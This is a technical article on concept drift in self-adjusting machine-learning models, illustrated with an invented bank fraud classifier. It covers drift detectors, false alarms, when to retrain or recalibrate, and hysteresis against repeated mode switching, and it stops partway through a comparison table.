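# Self-adjusting models under concept drift: mode switching, stability and monitoring

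## What self-adjusting models are and how they detect drift

Most deployed machine-learning models keep the parameters they learned from past data until someone retrains them. A self-adjusting model changes its own parameters, thresholds or operating mode while in use, without a person approving each change. People build such models to handle concept drift, in which the data change over time, especially the relation between the inputs and the correct outputs. As a result, a model that fitted last year's data performs worse on this year's. Concept drift occurs in fraud detection, electricity markets, patient monitoring and ageing industrial machines.

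Consider a bank whose classifier gives every card payment a fraud score and flags the payments that score above a threshold. The system has two modes, that is, two distinct configurations it can switch between. In standard mode it flags only high scores; in cautious mode the threshold is lower and more payments go to human reviewers. In normal times the classifier gets 10% of payments wrong. The bank learns the correct answer for a payment, its label, when a customer disputes the charge or a reviewer checks it, which may be weeks later. The bank is invented, every calculation about it is an illustration, and the 10% is there for easy arithmetic. (Real fraud is so rare that a real bank would count missed fraud and false accusations separately.)

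### Kinds of drift

Here $X$ stands for the inputs, such as amount, merchant, country and hour, and $y$ for the correct answer, fraud or not. *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) defines drift between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ as a change in the joint distribution, $p_{t_0}(X,y) \neq p_{t_1}(X,y)$. Since $p(X,y) = p(X)\,p(y|X)$, it matters a good deal which factor has changed.

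Real drift is a change in $p(y|X)$, which changes the correct answers. Suppose thieves start testing stolen cards with small supermarket payments at midday. Such a payment was almost certainly legitimate last month but is now often fraudulent. The drift is virtual if only $p(X)$ changes, as when more customers shop abroad in December but each kind of payment is as likely to be fraudulent as it was in November.

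Virtual drift can still raise the error rate. Suppose the classifier gets 8% of domestic payments and 20% of foreign payments wrong. If one payment in six is foreign, the overall error rate is 10%. If half the payments in December are foreign, it rises to 14%, although no correct answer has changed.

Researchers use the terms for drift inconsistently. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) reports about half a dozen other names for real drift, including concept shift and permanent drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) uses card fraud to show real and virtual drift happening at once, but it classes holiday spending as real drift and new fraud tactics as virtual drift, which is usually the reverse of what its own definitions imply.

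Drift also varies in its timing. Abrupt drift replaces the old pattern all at once, as when a chemical plant installs a sensor with a different calibration. In gradual drift, the two patterns coexist for a while, and the new one accounts for a growing share of the data. Some writers treat incremental drift, a slow change through intermediate states, as a separate type. Recurring drift brings back an earlier pattern, such as Christmas shopping, and a system that has discarded its December model has to learn it again. A single unusual day is an outlier, and the system should not adapt to it.

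### Ways of adapting

Passive adaptation updates the model with each new example or batch, whether or not anything has changed. Active adaptation updates it only when a detector, a component that tests the incoming data for change, signals a change. Passive methods cope well with slow drift but require constant computation. Active methods avoid the constant updates and show when the change happened, but they must wait for the detector. Many systems do both. Adaptive Random Forest, an ensemble of decision trees, updates its trees with every example and also runs a drift detector on each tree. Khan and Sadaoui classify it as passive.

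The smallest change a system can make is to its decision threshold, which alters what the bank flags without altering any score. It can also update the model's parameters or change the window of past data the model learns from, usually by shrinking the window after a drift signal and letting it grow in quiet periods. A short window helps the model follow change quickly but makes it perform worse when the data are stable, while a long window does the opposite. The largest change is a reset, which returns parameters or internal estimates to a fixed starting state. In the experiments of *The Window Dilemma* (2026), an alarm from an external detector resets the base model, which then learns from scratch, whereas Adaptive Random Forest replaces only individual trees.

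Mode switching differs from the previous approaches because the alternatives exist before drift occurs. The 2013 survey describes a related design by Bach and Maloof with two models, a stable one trained on a long history and a reactive one trained on a short recent window. The stable model makes the predictions. When the reactive model becomes clearly more accurate, the system treats this as evidence of drift and replaces the stable model.

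Test-time adaptation means updating a deployed model on the same data it has to make predictions for, usually without correct labels. The system might use the latest batch to re-estimate the averages with which it normalises its inputs, or adjust the model's parameters so that predictions on that batch become more confident. The bank could therefore adapt its model in the weeks before its labels arrive. But confident predictions can be wrong, and the second method can make the model more confident in its mistakes.

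### The adaptation loop

For the bank, one turn of the loop goes as follows.

1. The classifier scores a payment and flags it or lets it through.
2. The system receives a label for that payment, or a substitute for one, such as the model's confidence or the distribution of the inputs.
3. It computes a statistic, for instance the error rate over the last thousand labelled payments.
4. If the statistic passes a limit, the detector signals.
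5. The system retrains on recent payments, moves the threshold or switches mode.
6. The changed classifier scores the next payment.

The choice in step 2 limits which changes the rest of the loop can find. In *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) injected known changes into seven real datasets and compared 14 detectors. ABCD(X), which uses only the input features, had the best average rank (1.0) when features were abruptly swapped, but an average rank of 13.1 when the inputs stayed the same and one class took on another's label. Refining the detector cannot fix this, because unlabelled data contain no trace of a change in $p(y|X)$ if $p(X)$ stays the same.

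Step 6 turns the procedure into a feedback loop because the next errors come from the changed classifier. The statistic in step 3 then reflects both the drift and the system's last reaction to it. The decisions can also affect the labels. For example, a payment that the bank blocks will never produce a customer dispute.

Feedback loops can oscillate when they combine delay with strong reactions. Suppose drift leaves the bank's threshold 10 points too high, and each day the system measures how far off the threshold is and moves it by exactly that amount. With same-day labels, one correction fixes the error. If the labels come one day late, each correction uses the previous day's deviation. The daily deviation then runs 10, 10, 0, −10, −10, 0, 10 and so on without ever settling, because on the day the threshold is correct, the system still applies the correction for the day before.

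If the system corrects a fraction $r$ of the deviation it measured $d$ days ago, then $e_{t+1} = e_t - r\,e_{t-d}$. The swings die out only if $r$ is below $2\sin(\pi/(4d+2))$. For a delay of one day the limit is 1, which is the case above. For 30 days it is about 0.05, so a daily correction of more than about 5% of the measured deviation makes the swings grow. Real systems don't follow this equation exactly, but later labels still lower the safe adaptation rate, which is how much the model may change per observation, update or unit of time.

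### Three kinds of detector

**Cumulative sums.** A single bad batch proves little, but many slightly bad batches in a row do. CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, adds up the excess. Let $x_t$ be the amount by which the error rate in batch $t$ exceeds its normal level, and let $k$ be an allowance for harmless variation. Starting from $g_0 = 0$,

$$g_t = \max(0,\; g_{t-1} + x_t - k).$$

The detector signals drift when $g_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$, then resets the sum to zero. The sum cannot fall below zero, so a long period of good performance cannot build up a negative total that would mask later poor performance.

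Suppose the bank uses batches of 100 labelled payments, with $k$ at 3 percentage points and $h$ at 10. If the error rate rises from 10% to 16%, each batch adds 3 points to the sum on average, and the alarm goes off at the fourth batch. A rise to 20% is detected in two batches. After a rise to 13%, the sum has no upward trend, so only chance variation will set off the alarm.

In the lecture slides *Statistical Process Control*, Bourazas (2026) recommends setting $k$ to half the shift one wants to catch, as the bank did here for a shift of 6 points. Bourazas warns that a small $k$ reacts slowly to large shifts, while the 2013 survey associates small values with faster detection and more false alarms. Both are right, because the effect depends on $h$. With $h$ fixed, a smaller $k$ makes all alarms come sooner, including false ones. If the designer then raises $h$ to bring the false alarms back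 down, large shifts take longer to detect.

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant for cases where nobody knows the normal level in advance. It compares each raw value $x_t$ with the running average so far, $\bar{x}_t$:

$$m_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}(x_t - \bar{x}_t - k), \qquad PH_T = m_T - \min_{t \le T} m_t.$$

The test signals a change when $PH_T$ exceeds $h$. Subtracting the minimum serves the same purpose as the floor in CUSUM. The drawback is that the running average rises after a change, so the excess shrinks while the test is still summing it.

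**Window comparison.** ADWIN (adaptive windowing) keeps a window $W$ of recent values, tries different ways of cutting it into an older part $W_0$ and a newer part $W_1$, and compares their means. If the means differ by more than

$$\varepsilon_{cut} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{2m}\ln\frac{4|W|}{\delta}},$$

it signals a change and drops the older part. Here $|W|$ is the number of values in the window, $\delta$ is a confidence parameter (smaller means fewer false alarms), and $m$ is the harmonic mean of the two parts' lengths in the survey by Gama and colleagues. Some versions use half that value for $m$, which raises the limit by a factor of about 1.4, so it is worth checking which one a software library implements.

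With the survey's version and $\delta = 0.2$, the limit is 7.3 percentage points when each half of the window contains 1,000 payments. An increase in the bank's error rate from 10% to 16% would normally stay below that limit and go undetected. With 4,000 payments in each half, the limit falls to 3.9 points, and the same increase would normally exceed it. ADWIN therefore needs no fixed window length, because its window grows while it detects no change, and a longer window lets it detect smaller changes.

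**Warning and drift levels.** The Drift Detection Method, DDM, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. After $i$ labelled examples it has an error rate $p_i$ with standard deviation $s_i = \sqrt{p_i(1-p_i)/i}$. It stores the values $p_{min}$ and $s_{min}$ from the point where $p_i + s_i$ was lowest, and applies two rules:

- warning if $p_i + s_i \ge p_{min} + 2s_{min}$
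- drift if $p_i + s_i \ge p_{min} + 3s_{min}$

The system starts collecting examples for a new model at the warning, while the old one keeps predicting. If the error rate reaches the drift level, the new model, trained only on examples since the warning, replaces the old one. If the error rate falls again, the system treats the warning as a false alarm and keeps the old model.

After 900 labelled payments at 10% error, the bank's $s_{min}$ is 0.01, so the warning level is 0.12 and the drift level is 0.13. If the error rate on new payments then jumps to 20%, the warning comes after roughly 100 of them and the drift signal after roughly 230, which leaves only about 130 payments for training the new model. After 9,000 payments at 10% error instead of 900, the drift signal takes about 610 new payments, because the longer record of low error dilutes the new errors. A later variant called RDDM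 discards old examples for this reason.

DDM did well in its original tests. On Australian electricity prices, a decision tree trained on all the data had an error rate of 18.7% on the last day. Training it on only the 3,836 recent examples that DDM selected cut the error to 10.4%, which equalled the best result of an extensive search over training periods. However, with a perceptron, a simple linear classifier, using DDM slightly raised the final error on three of eight artificial datasets.

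Newer detectors generally outperform these classic ones. In the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, SEED and STEPD were the most consistent, although DDM ranked first for gradual changes in how often each class occurs. Page-Hinkley ranked near the bottom in almost every setting, even after tuning. SEED is an adaptation of ADWIN, so ADWIN's window idea is still effective, though its original implementation performs less well.

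### False alarms and delay

A false alarm is a signal of drift when none has occurred, and the false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms per unit of time or per fixed number of observations. Quality-control engineers often use the average run length instead, which SAS, the statistics-software company, defines as the expected number of samples before a signal. It should be long while the process is on target and short after a shift.

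If every check has the same independent probability $\alpha$ of a false alarm, the average run length without drift is $1/\alpha$ checks. The worked example in SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* uses $\alpha = 0.0027$, which gives about 370 checks. For the bank, that would mean roughly one false alarm a year with daily checks, or one every 15 days with hourly checks. Run lengths vary around this average, and there is a 24% chance of a false alarm within the first 100 checks. CUSUM carries its sum from one check to the next, so this formula does not apply, and designers take the run length from published tables or simulate it.

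Detection delay is the time from the change to the signal, written as $t_{detection} - t_{drift}$ in *Evolving Machine Learning* (Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025). Making a given detector more sensitive shortens the delay but causes more false alarms. Average delay can also make a detector that misses many drifts look better than it is, because the average leaves out missed drifts. Cerqueira and colleagues therefore interpret their delay measure alongside the share of drifts detected.

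Their benchmark, like many, supplies each label immediately after the prediction, but the bank has to wait for its labels. If they take a month to arrive, that month is added to the time it takes to process the 230 payments that DDM needed in the illustration. At a few thousand payments a day, the wait for labels is nearly all of the delay.

### Detectors and monitors

Hinder et al. (2024) note that drift may call for adapting the model or alerting a human operator. The detector triggers adaptation, while a separate monitor shows people whether the system is still working acceptably. The bank might accept a detector that causes an unnecessary retraining every month, if retraining is cheap and harmless, but the fraud team would soon ignore a monitor that raised false alarms that often. The monitor also has to cover harm that the detector missed or that the adaptation caused. One way to do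 this is to compare the live system with a frozen model, a copy that receives no updates.

Research has mostly focused on detecting drift. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) points out that this work establishes whether a change occurred but not what to do next, and that retraining is the implicit default. Other possible responses are to alert someone or roll back to an earlier released version of the model.

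A system that acts on its own signals can go wrong in three ways. First, it can switch modes too often. The bank's classifier might enter cautious mode after a bad day, leave it after a good one and enter it again on the third, even though the days differ only by chance. A common remedy is hysteresis, which sets a stricter threshold for entering a mode than for staying in it. Second, the system can become unstable. Each update builds on the last, and the model moves away from a state that worked or swings around it without settling. Third, the people responsible can lose oversight. They may no longer know which model is making the decisions, or they may miss a real change. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) shows that a model's own adaptation can bring the error rate back down before any alarm goes off.

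## Deciding whether a detected change should trigger adaptation

Even a correct drift alarm shows only that the data have changed. An update makes sense if the new model will make fewer mistakes than the current one over the whole time it is in use. It may not, because the rule the current model learned may still hold, or the change may end before the model has relearned. The model is also less accurate while it relearns.

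### When the error rises but the best rule stays the same

Many systems retrain when the model's error rises. They usually track the interleaved test-train error, which is measured on each new example before the model learns from it. In *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning*, Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues (2022) asked when a rise in this error means retraining would help.

The answer is easiest to see if one splits the error into two parts:

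$$L_t(h) = L_t^* + R_t(h).$$

$L_t(h)$ is the error of model $h$ at time $t$, $L_t^*$ is the lowest error any model of the same kind could reach on the data at that time, and $R_t(h)$ is the difference between the two. Retraining can reduce only $R_t(h)$, but an error-based detector measures only the total, $L_t(h)$.

Suppose the bank's understaffed review team mislabels 5% of payments at random. The classifier's measured error rises from 10% to 14% (0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × 0.05), and a detector correctly signals that the relation between payments and labels has changed. But the best rule for telling fraud from honest payments is still the same. What the model learned from a year of data is still valid, and a replacement trained on a few hundred recent, noisier payments would probably be worse. If thieves learn to imitate ordinary customers more closely, $L_t^*$ also rises, and retraining can't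 lower it.

The error can also stay level when the model needs an update. Suppose better labelling lowers the best possible error from 10% to 4%, while a new fraud tactic adds 6 points to the current model's error. The measured error is still 10%, so no alarm goes off, although retraining could remove more than half the errors.

Hinder and colleagues prove that the common practice is sound if $L_t^*$ is constant and the learning algorithm finds a nearly optimal model when it has enough data. Under those conditions, retraining helps exactly when the current model's error has risen. If $L_t^*$ changes, the error can rise while the current model is still the best available, or fail to rise when it no longer is. The first can happen only if the task has become harder, and the second only if it has become easier.

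The bank can't observe $L_t^*$ directly. It can estimate label noise by having two reviewers check the same payments, or it can train a candidate model on recent payments and compare it with the current model on payments that neither was trained on. The comparison is safer, because the theorem assumes plenty of new data and the bank will have little just after a change.

Virtual drift changes the inputs but not the correct answers. Hinder and colleagues show that whether it harms a model depends on the model. Suppose fraud at home mostly involves large payments and fraud abroad mostly small ones. A simple linear classifier trained on domestic payments learns to treat large payments as suspicious. If most customers then go abroad, it has to learn the opposite, although no correct answer has changed. A decision tree can hold both rules at once. *A comprehensive analysis of concept drift locality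 in data streams* (Aguiar and Cano, 2023), by contrast, describes virtual drift as harmless to the model and worth detecting mainly so that the system can avoid needless adaptation.

In their experiments with eight kinds of model on 11 datasets, virtual drift lowered accuracy in nearly every combination. Models retrained on old and new data together mostly did about as well as models that had met no drift when the drift was virtual, but did worse when it was real. A system that discards its old data after every alarm therefore loses useful examples whenever the drift is virtual.

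### Better detection does not always give a better model

Vaquet and Hinder (2026), in *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?*, tested how much a detector's quality affects the accuracy of the model it controls. They generated 500 streams of each of four standard synthetic types (Agrawal, RandomRBF, SEA and Sine). Each stream had 1,000 examples and one abrupt real drift at a random point between examples 450 and 550.

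Vaquet and Hinder tested three learners with three detectors on the four stream types, for a total of 36 configurations. The learners were k-nearest neighbours, logistic regression and a Hoeffding tree, which is a decision tree that grows as data arrive. The detectors were ADWIN, FHDDM and KSWIN, all window-based and each run at six levels of sensitivity. Every learner updated continuously, and an alarm also reset it. For comparison, they ran an oracle that reset the model exactly at the drift and a passive version that never reset it. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within 100 examples before or after the drift, since a reset just before the drift leaves much the same model as one just after.

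The first hypothesis was that detecting drift improves accuracy. It held clearly on Sine, where the drift flips the labels, and detection also lowered the error on Agrawal. On SEA, where the drift shifts a parameter only slightly, streams with a correct alarm had a higher error than streams without one, and the passive version did about as well as the oracle. On RandomRBF, detection helped the tree and logistic regression a little but not k-nearest neighbours.

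The other three hypotheses were that false alarms, late alarms and repeated correct alarms are each associated with higher error. Vaquet and Hinder tested each hypothesis with correlations, counting only those with p < 0.001. The table gives the number of configurations with each result.

| As this increased | Error was higher | Error was lower | No significant link |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number of false alarms | 26 | 2 | 8 |
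| Distance of the first alarm from the drift | 23 | 3 | 10 |
| Number of correct alarms | 12 | 2 | 15 |

Both configurations in which more false alarms went with lower error used ADWIN. All three exceptions to the finding on timing combined k-nearest neighbours with FHDDM. On Agrawal, the timing of the alarm mattered only within about 100 examples of the drift.

The last row covers only 29 configurations, and to get enough cases Vaquet and Hinder had to widen the window for a correct alarm to 200 examples on either side. The result is still plausible, because a second correct alarm resets a model that has just begun to learn the new pattern, so the model also loses what it learned from those first examples.

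These are correlations, and some of the effect may run the other way, since a model that predicts badly for another reason can also set off more alarms. The streams are also short: a model reset at example 600 has only 400 examples left in which to recover, so one false alarm does far more harm than it would in a stream of millions. All the drifts were abrupt and every alarm caused a full reset, so the counts provide little evidence about gradual drift or gentler updates.

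The choice of abrupt real drift should have favoured detection, though. Vaquet and Hinder chose it because it had raised model error most in earlier experiments. Those experiments found only marginal increases in error on real-world datasets. They conclude that passive learning can be as effective as detection when drift is mild. If a system already learns continuously, the question is whether an alarm should trigger anything beyond that learning.

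### Drift that ends too soon

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*, prove that even a perfect detector, with no delay and no false alarms, can lower accuracy. Their simplest case is a drift that lasts for a single example. A system that ignores it gets that example wrong and carries on. A system that detects it adapts to the new pattern, finds that the old one has returned and has to adapt back. Compared with ignoring the drift, the expected number of extra errors is

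$$(A_s - A_m) + n\,(A_s - A_r),$$

where $A_s$ is the accuracy of the settled model, $A_m$ its accuracy on the first example after the old pattern returns, $n$ the number of examples it needs to relearn that pattern and $A_r$ its average accuracy meanwhile. If the bank's classifier is normally 90% accurate but averages 80% over the 1,000 payments it takes to relearn, the detour costs about 100 extra errors. The drift itself affected one payment.

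Lu and colleagues extend the argument to longer drifts. After an abrupt change, waiting briefly can provide more examples of the new pattern for training the new model. During a gradual change, a detector that signals every small step keeps restarting training, whereas a single late update can train the model on data that have settled. Waiting is worthwhile only if this gain outweighs the errors the old model makes in the meantime.

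A break-even calculation makes the trade-off concrete. Let $C$ be the number of extra errors that an update causes, $\Delta$ the increase in the error rate that it corrects and $p$ the share of alarms that are real. If false alarms cause updates of the same cost, updating pays off once the drift has lasted for

$$N = \frac{C}{p\,\Delta}$$

further predictions. Suppose an update costs the bank 100 extra errors and corrects a drift that adds 3 percentage points of error. If every alarm is real, the update pays only after about 3,333 predictions. If one alarm in four is real, each useful update has to cover the cost of three useless ones, and the figure rises to 13,333. At 3,000 payments a day, that is between four and five days.

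The drift has to last that long after the update, not just after the drift began. If labels take a month to arrive, a bank can only update its model for a three-week fraud campaign after the campaign has ended.

The share of alarms that are real depends heavily on how many statistics can trigger an update. Suppose the bank checks its error rate every hour, with a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each check. A year has 8,760 hours, so the bank should expect about 9 false triggers a year. If any of 50 signals, such as the average amount and the share of payments from each country, can trigger an update, it should expect about 438.

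Suppose three real drifts occur each year and the bank detects them all. With one signal, about one alarm in four is real, as in the calculation above. With 50 signals, only one in 147 is real, and the break-even point moves to 490,000 predictions, more than five months of payments. The false updates alone would cause about 43,800 extra errors a year, more than the 32,850 that a permanent 3-point drift would cause if the bank never updated.

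Some of the 50 signals will move together, so several alarms may lead to one update. The bank could lower the false-alarm chance to 0.002% per signal, which brings the expected number of false alarms back to about 9 a year. However, real drifts would take longer to detect. A simpler choice is to let only a few signals trigger updates and use the others to help people find the cause.

### Adjusting the threshold after each alarm

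Lu and colleagues also prove that no fixed threshold suits every stream. They consider two streams that are identical up to and including the first example of a new pattern. The new pattern is permanent in one stream but disappears after that example in the other. A threshold low enough to detect the permanent change at once will also react to the momentary one, because no detector can distinguish the streams while they are still identical.

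Their method therefore postpones the decision until after the alarm. It runs three versions of the model side by side for a few batches of data:

- A version adapted on the previous batch represents the possibility that the alarm came too late. If it predicts best, the method lowers the threshold to the detector's previous value.
- A version adapted on the current batch represents a well-timed alarm. If it wins, the threshold stays where it is.
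- A version that does not adapt to the alarm represents a false alarm. If it wins, the method raises the threshold to just above the value that set off the alarm.

The version that wins the trial becomes the working model. During the trial, the version that did best on the latest batch makes the next predictions, so the system never has to commit to an update before it has some results.

On a dataset of flight delays, the detector HDDM-W raised 36 alarms with a fixed threshold, and the classifier was 48.64% accurate, about what random guessing achieves on yes-or-no questions. With the changing threshold, the detector raised three alarms and accuracy rose to 58.31%. The method also improved most of the combinations of detector, classifier and dataset that Lu and colleagues tried. Varying the length of the trial from one to ten batches made little difference.

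The changing threshold sometimes lowered accuracy. With a related detector, HDDM-A, and a classifier that trained only after alarms, accuracy on the flight data fell from 55.62% to 52.17%. Lu and colleagues attribute such cases to a version that does well by chance during the short trial. On the same data, ADLTER, an adaptive method based on boosted decision trees, reached 70.00%, compared with 65.62% for the best ensemble with a changing threshold.

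The theory behind the method is weaker than the description "strictly superior" suggests. The theorem is that the best sequence of thresholds is at least as good as the best fixed threshold. This must be true, because a sequence can keep the same value throughout. The proof also chooses the best threshold for each stretch of data in hindsight, so it does not guarantee that an algorithm can find those thresholds as the data arrive. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

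For the bank, the main obstacle is again the delay in getting labels. The trial needs labels for each batch, and they arrive a month late, so it would take at least a month, and the bank would have to run three models in the meantime. The version that does not adapt is still worth running because it lets the bank estimate what would have happened without the update.

### How the choice of window affects detection

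The result of a window comparison depends on where the detector divides older data from newer. Suppose that 500 payments ago the bank's error rate jumped from 10% to 16%, and its detector compares the last 1,000 payments with the 1,000 before them. Half of the newer 1,000 predate the jump, so their average error rate is 13%, and the detector measures a rise of 3 points instead of 6. A rule that triggers retraining only after large changes could then fail to trigger it when it is needed.

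*The Window Dilemma* gives an example of gradual drift in which a variable's mean climbs steadily from 0 to 10. If the detector cuts the window in the middle, the averages of the two halves differ by only about 5. If the newer part contains just the last few values, its average is close to 10, but the older part averages about 5 and no longer represents the start. No single cut produces one part that represents the start and another that represents the end. Even ADWIN, which tries many cuts, compares averages over stretches of data rather than the distributions at two moments.

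The paper argues more broadly that drift detection is ill-posed, because outside synthetic data nobody knows when the real drifts happened, so the alarms can't be checked. Better accuracy after an alarm doesn't show that drift occurred, since the model may have improved simply by training on newer data.

Its experiments compared models with and without drift detectors on 11 real or partly real streams. Two ordinary random forests without detectors were retrained at fixed intervals, one on all the data so far and the other on only the latest block. The experiments also included two forests designed for streams, including the Adaptive Random Forest, which has built-in detectors. When these had to update on the same schedule as the ordinary forests, an ordinary forest was the most accurate on every stream, and on eight of the 11 it was the one retrained on all the data.

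The results favour regular updates but give little reason to wait for an alarm before making them. On a stream with ten classes, a forest trained only once, on the first 100 examples, reached 14.2% accuracy, while the forest that kept retraining on all the data reached 81.3%. The results also show that the type of classifier often matters more than the detector. When each model could update at its own rate, the Adaptive Random Forest had the best median rank.

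*The Window Dilemma* also notes that detectors which signal more often tend to produce more accurate models, up to a point. Differences in the data probably explain why this seems to contradict the finding that false alarms go with higher error. The synthetic streams of Vaquet and Hinder change only at the single drift, so an extra reset has no benefit. Real streams often keep changing, and neighbouring examples tend to resemble each other, both of which favour a model trained on the newest examples.

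An update can add new examples by moving the end of the training window forward, and it can discard old ones by moving the start forward. Adding examples is usually safe if their labels are sound, but discarding them can lose valid knowledge. The bank could therefore add newly labelled payments every week without waiting for an alarm, and require stronger evidence before it drops old ones.

### Improvements and local changes

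A detector that tests for any difference between two averages also raises an alarm when the model improves. Suppose an update brings the bank's error rate back down from 16% to 10%. ADWIN can flag this drop as a second drift, and if every alarm causes a reset, the system discards the newly improved model.

*Dually Hierarchical Drift Adaptation for Online Configuration Performance Learning* (Xiang, Gong and Chen, 2025) deals with this in models that predict how fast a program will run under given settings. It adds a filter to ADWIN that lets an alarm through only if the error is rising. The same filter would suit the bank's detector, but the bank's monitor should still report large improvements to staff, because a sudden fall in the error rate may mean that customers' fraud reports have stopped reaching the system.

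A change can also be real and harmful but confined to a small part of the data. If thieves change their tactics only at petrol stations, a full reset discards everything the model has learned about other payments. Aguiar and Cano classify drift by how many classes it affects and by whether it replaces the whole distribution of a class or only adds to it. They warn that local drift can be very hard to detect even when it ruins predictions in one region.

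Xiang and colleagues built a system that divides the data into regions and trains a separate model for each. If the error rises in one region, the system retrains only that region's model. It rebuilds all the models only when the division no longer fits the data.

In tests on eight software systems, this approach had the lowest median prediction error on six. One exception was the web server NGINX, where the drift was small and retraining at every step gave an error of 9%, against 11% for this approach. The bank could use the same idea by keeping separate models for online and in-shop payments, for example, but each would have fewer labelled examples of fraud to learn from.

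### Responses short of retraining

Recalibration is an option between retraining and doing nothing. If fraud becomes twice as common among all kinds of payment, a fraud classifier may still rank payments correctly but give probabilities that are too low. Recalibration corrects this by mapping the old scores to new probabilities without changing the ranking. It needs less data than retraining and leaves the underlying model intact.

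Rahman and Tabassum (2026), in *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift*, turned this into a rule with graded responses. Once a year, the system measures how far the inputs have moved from those of recent years. It also measures calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, and AUC, the chance that the model ranks a random bad case above a random good one. Then it chooses a response:

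- With little drift, it does nothing.
- With moderate drift, it recalibrates if the calibration error has passed a limit and otherwise does nothing.
- With severe drift, it retrains. If the calibration error or AUC has passed its limit, it also recalibrates the new model.

Rahman and Tabassum tested the rule on one dataset of about 1.35 million loans issued between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which defaulted. The first model was trained on loans from before 2010, and the test covered the nine years from 2010 to 2018. They assigned a cost of 1 to each recalibration and 5 to each retraining, and measured volatility as the sum of the average year-to-year changes in AUC and calibration error.

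| Policy | Mean AUC | Mean calibration error | Volatility | Cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No updates | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.031 | 45 |
| Graded responses | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 12 |

The graded rule used one retraining and two recalibrations to achieve about 60% of the AUC improvement from yearly retraining. Yearly recalibration lowered the average calibration error but made performance less steady than making no updates. Rahman and Tabassum suggest that each new mapping fit the peculiarities of a single year too closely. Even a mild response such as recalibration can cause instability if the system repeats it mechanically.

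The evidence for the graded rule is weaker than it appears in the table. Rahman and Tabassum chose the rule's drift thresholds by comparing policies over the same nine years for which they report results. Its advantage in volatility is slight, and the 95% intervals for graded responses (0.026 to 0.069) and yearly retraining (0.028 to 0.066) overlap almost entirely. Volatility also measures only how steady a model's performance is, so a model that was equally bad every year would score perfectly. The graded rule did worse on calibration than yearly recalibration, which cost less.

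The cost of 12 is also puzzling, because one retraining and two recalibrations add up to 7. The total is 12 only if the first training counts as another retraining, but in that case the policy without updates should not have a cost of zero.

The rule also retrains after severe drift even when neither ranking nor calibration has got worse. This calls for caution because, as the results of Hinder and colleagues show, a large change in the inputs can leave the best prediction rule unchanged. A safer version would train a candidate model at that point and replace the current one only if the candidate did better on recent labelled data.

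The experiment assumes that all of a year's outcomes are known when the system makes its choice. The bank would often face severe drift before it had any labels for the new payments, so it could not confirm the damage or retrain on correct labels. It could still switch to cautious mode and send more payments to reviewers. That limits the harm, produces labels sooner and is easy to undo if the alarm is false.

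## Preventing repeated switching between modes

Entering cautious mode on weak evidence is harmful even though the mode is easy to undo, because the system will soon leave it on equally weak evidence. Every switch changes how many payments the reviewers receive and which payments get labels, and the bank can't plan staffing around a mode that lasts a day. Control engineers call this repeated switching chattering, and people who run computer clusters call it flapping.

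### How noise around one threshold causes switching

Suppose the bank divides its labelled payments into windows of 400 and uses a single threshold. It runs in cautious mode after a window with more than 12% errors, and in standard mode after any other window. The true error rate stays at 10%, but the measured rate varies by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.1 \times 0.9 / 400}$, or 1.5 percentage points. The threshold is only 1.33 standard deviations above the mean, so about 9.1% of windows exceed it.

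The mode changes whenever one window is above the threshold and the next is not, or the reverse. The chance of that is 2 × 0.091 × 0.909, so the bank should expect about 17 switches per 100 windows although nothing has changed. (These illustrations use the normal approximation. Exact binomial probabilities give 15.)

The calculation assumes that the windows are independent and that the mode does not affect the measured error rate. Both assumptions matter for the remedies.

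### Two thresholds

Hysteresis replaces the single threshold with two. Suppose the bank enters cautious mode when a window's error rate rises above 14.5% and leaves it when the rate falls below 11.5%. Between those values it stays in its current mode. At a true error rate of 10%, a window's error rate has a chance $a$ of about 0.00135 of exceeding the upper threshold and a chance $b$ of about 0.84 of falling below the lower one. The long-run average is $2ab/(a+b)$ switches per window, or about 0.27 per 100 windows. With one window a day, the bank would switch about once a year instead of once every six days.

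Setting the threshold for entering cautious mode at 14.5% rather than 12% slows the response. If the true error rate rises to 13%, a window's measured rate exceeds 12% with probability 0.72, so the mean wait for cautious mode is about 1.4 windows. The probability of exceeding 14.5% is only 0.19, which increases the mean wait to about 5.4 windows.

The system can also keep switching after it first enters cautious mode, which the mean wait does not measure. An error rate of 13% lies exactly halfway between the two thresholds, so the system is as likely to leave cautious mode after any window as it was to enter it. It would spend half its time in each mode and switch about 19 times per 100 windows. Hysteresis suppresses switching at the normal error rate, but the designer must also place the thresholds so that error rates that require action lie outside the gap between them.

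The gap between the error rates for entering and leaving cautious mode must also be wider than the effect of the switch itself. Suppose the gap is 3 points, the true error rate is 15% in standard mode, and cautious mode lowers it to 11%. Even without noise, the system would enter cautious mode at 15%, leave at 11%, and enter again when the rate returned to 15%, because switching changes the rate by 4 points. The bank can prevent this by basing the decision on the errors that the standard-mode threshold would have made on the same payments, which it can compute in either mode.

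DDM's warning and drift levels look similar but do another job, since the lower level starts preparations for a new model.

### Waiting for more evidence

Another remedy is to switch only after several signals in a row, such as two or three consecutive windows on the other side of the bank's 12% threshold. A minimum dwell time instead lets a single window trigger a switch but then holds the new mode for a set period. The table compares these rules with the previous ones, again for the invented bank, using a minimum dwell time of 10 windows.

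| Rule | Switches per 100 windows at 10% error | Time in cautious mode at 10% error | Mean wait after a rise to 13%, in windows | Switches per 100 windows at 13% error |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One threshold, 12% | 17 | 9% | 1.4 | 40 |
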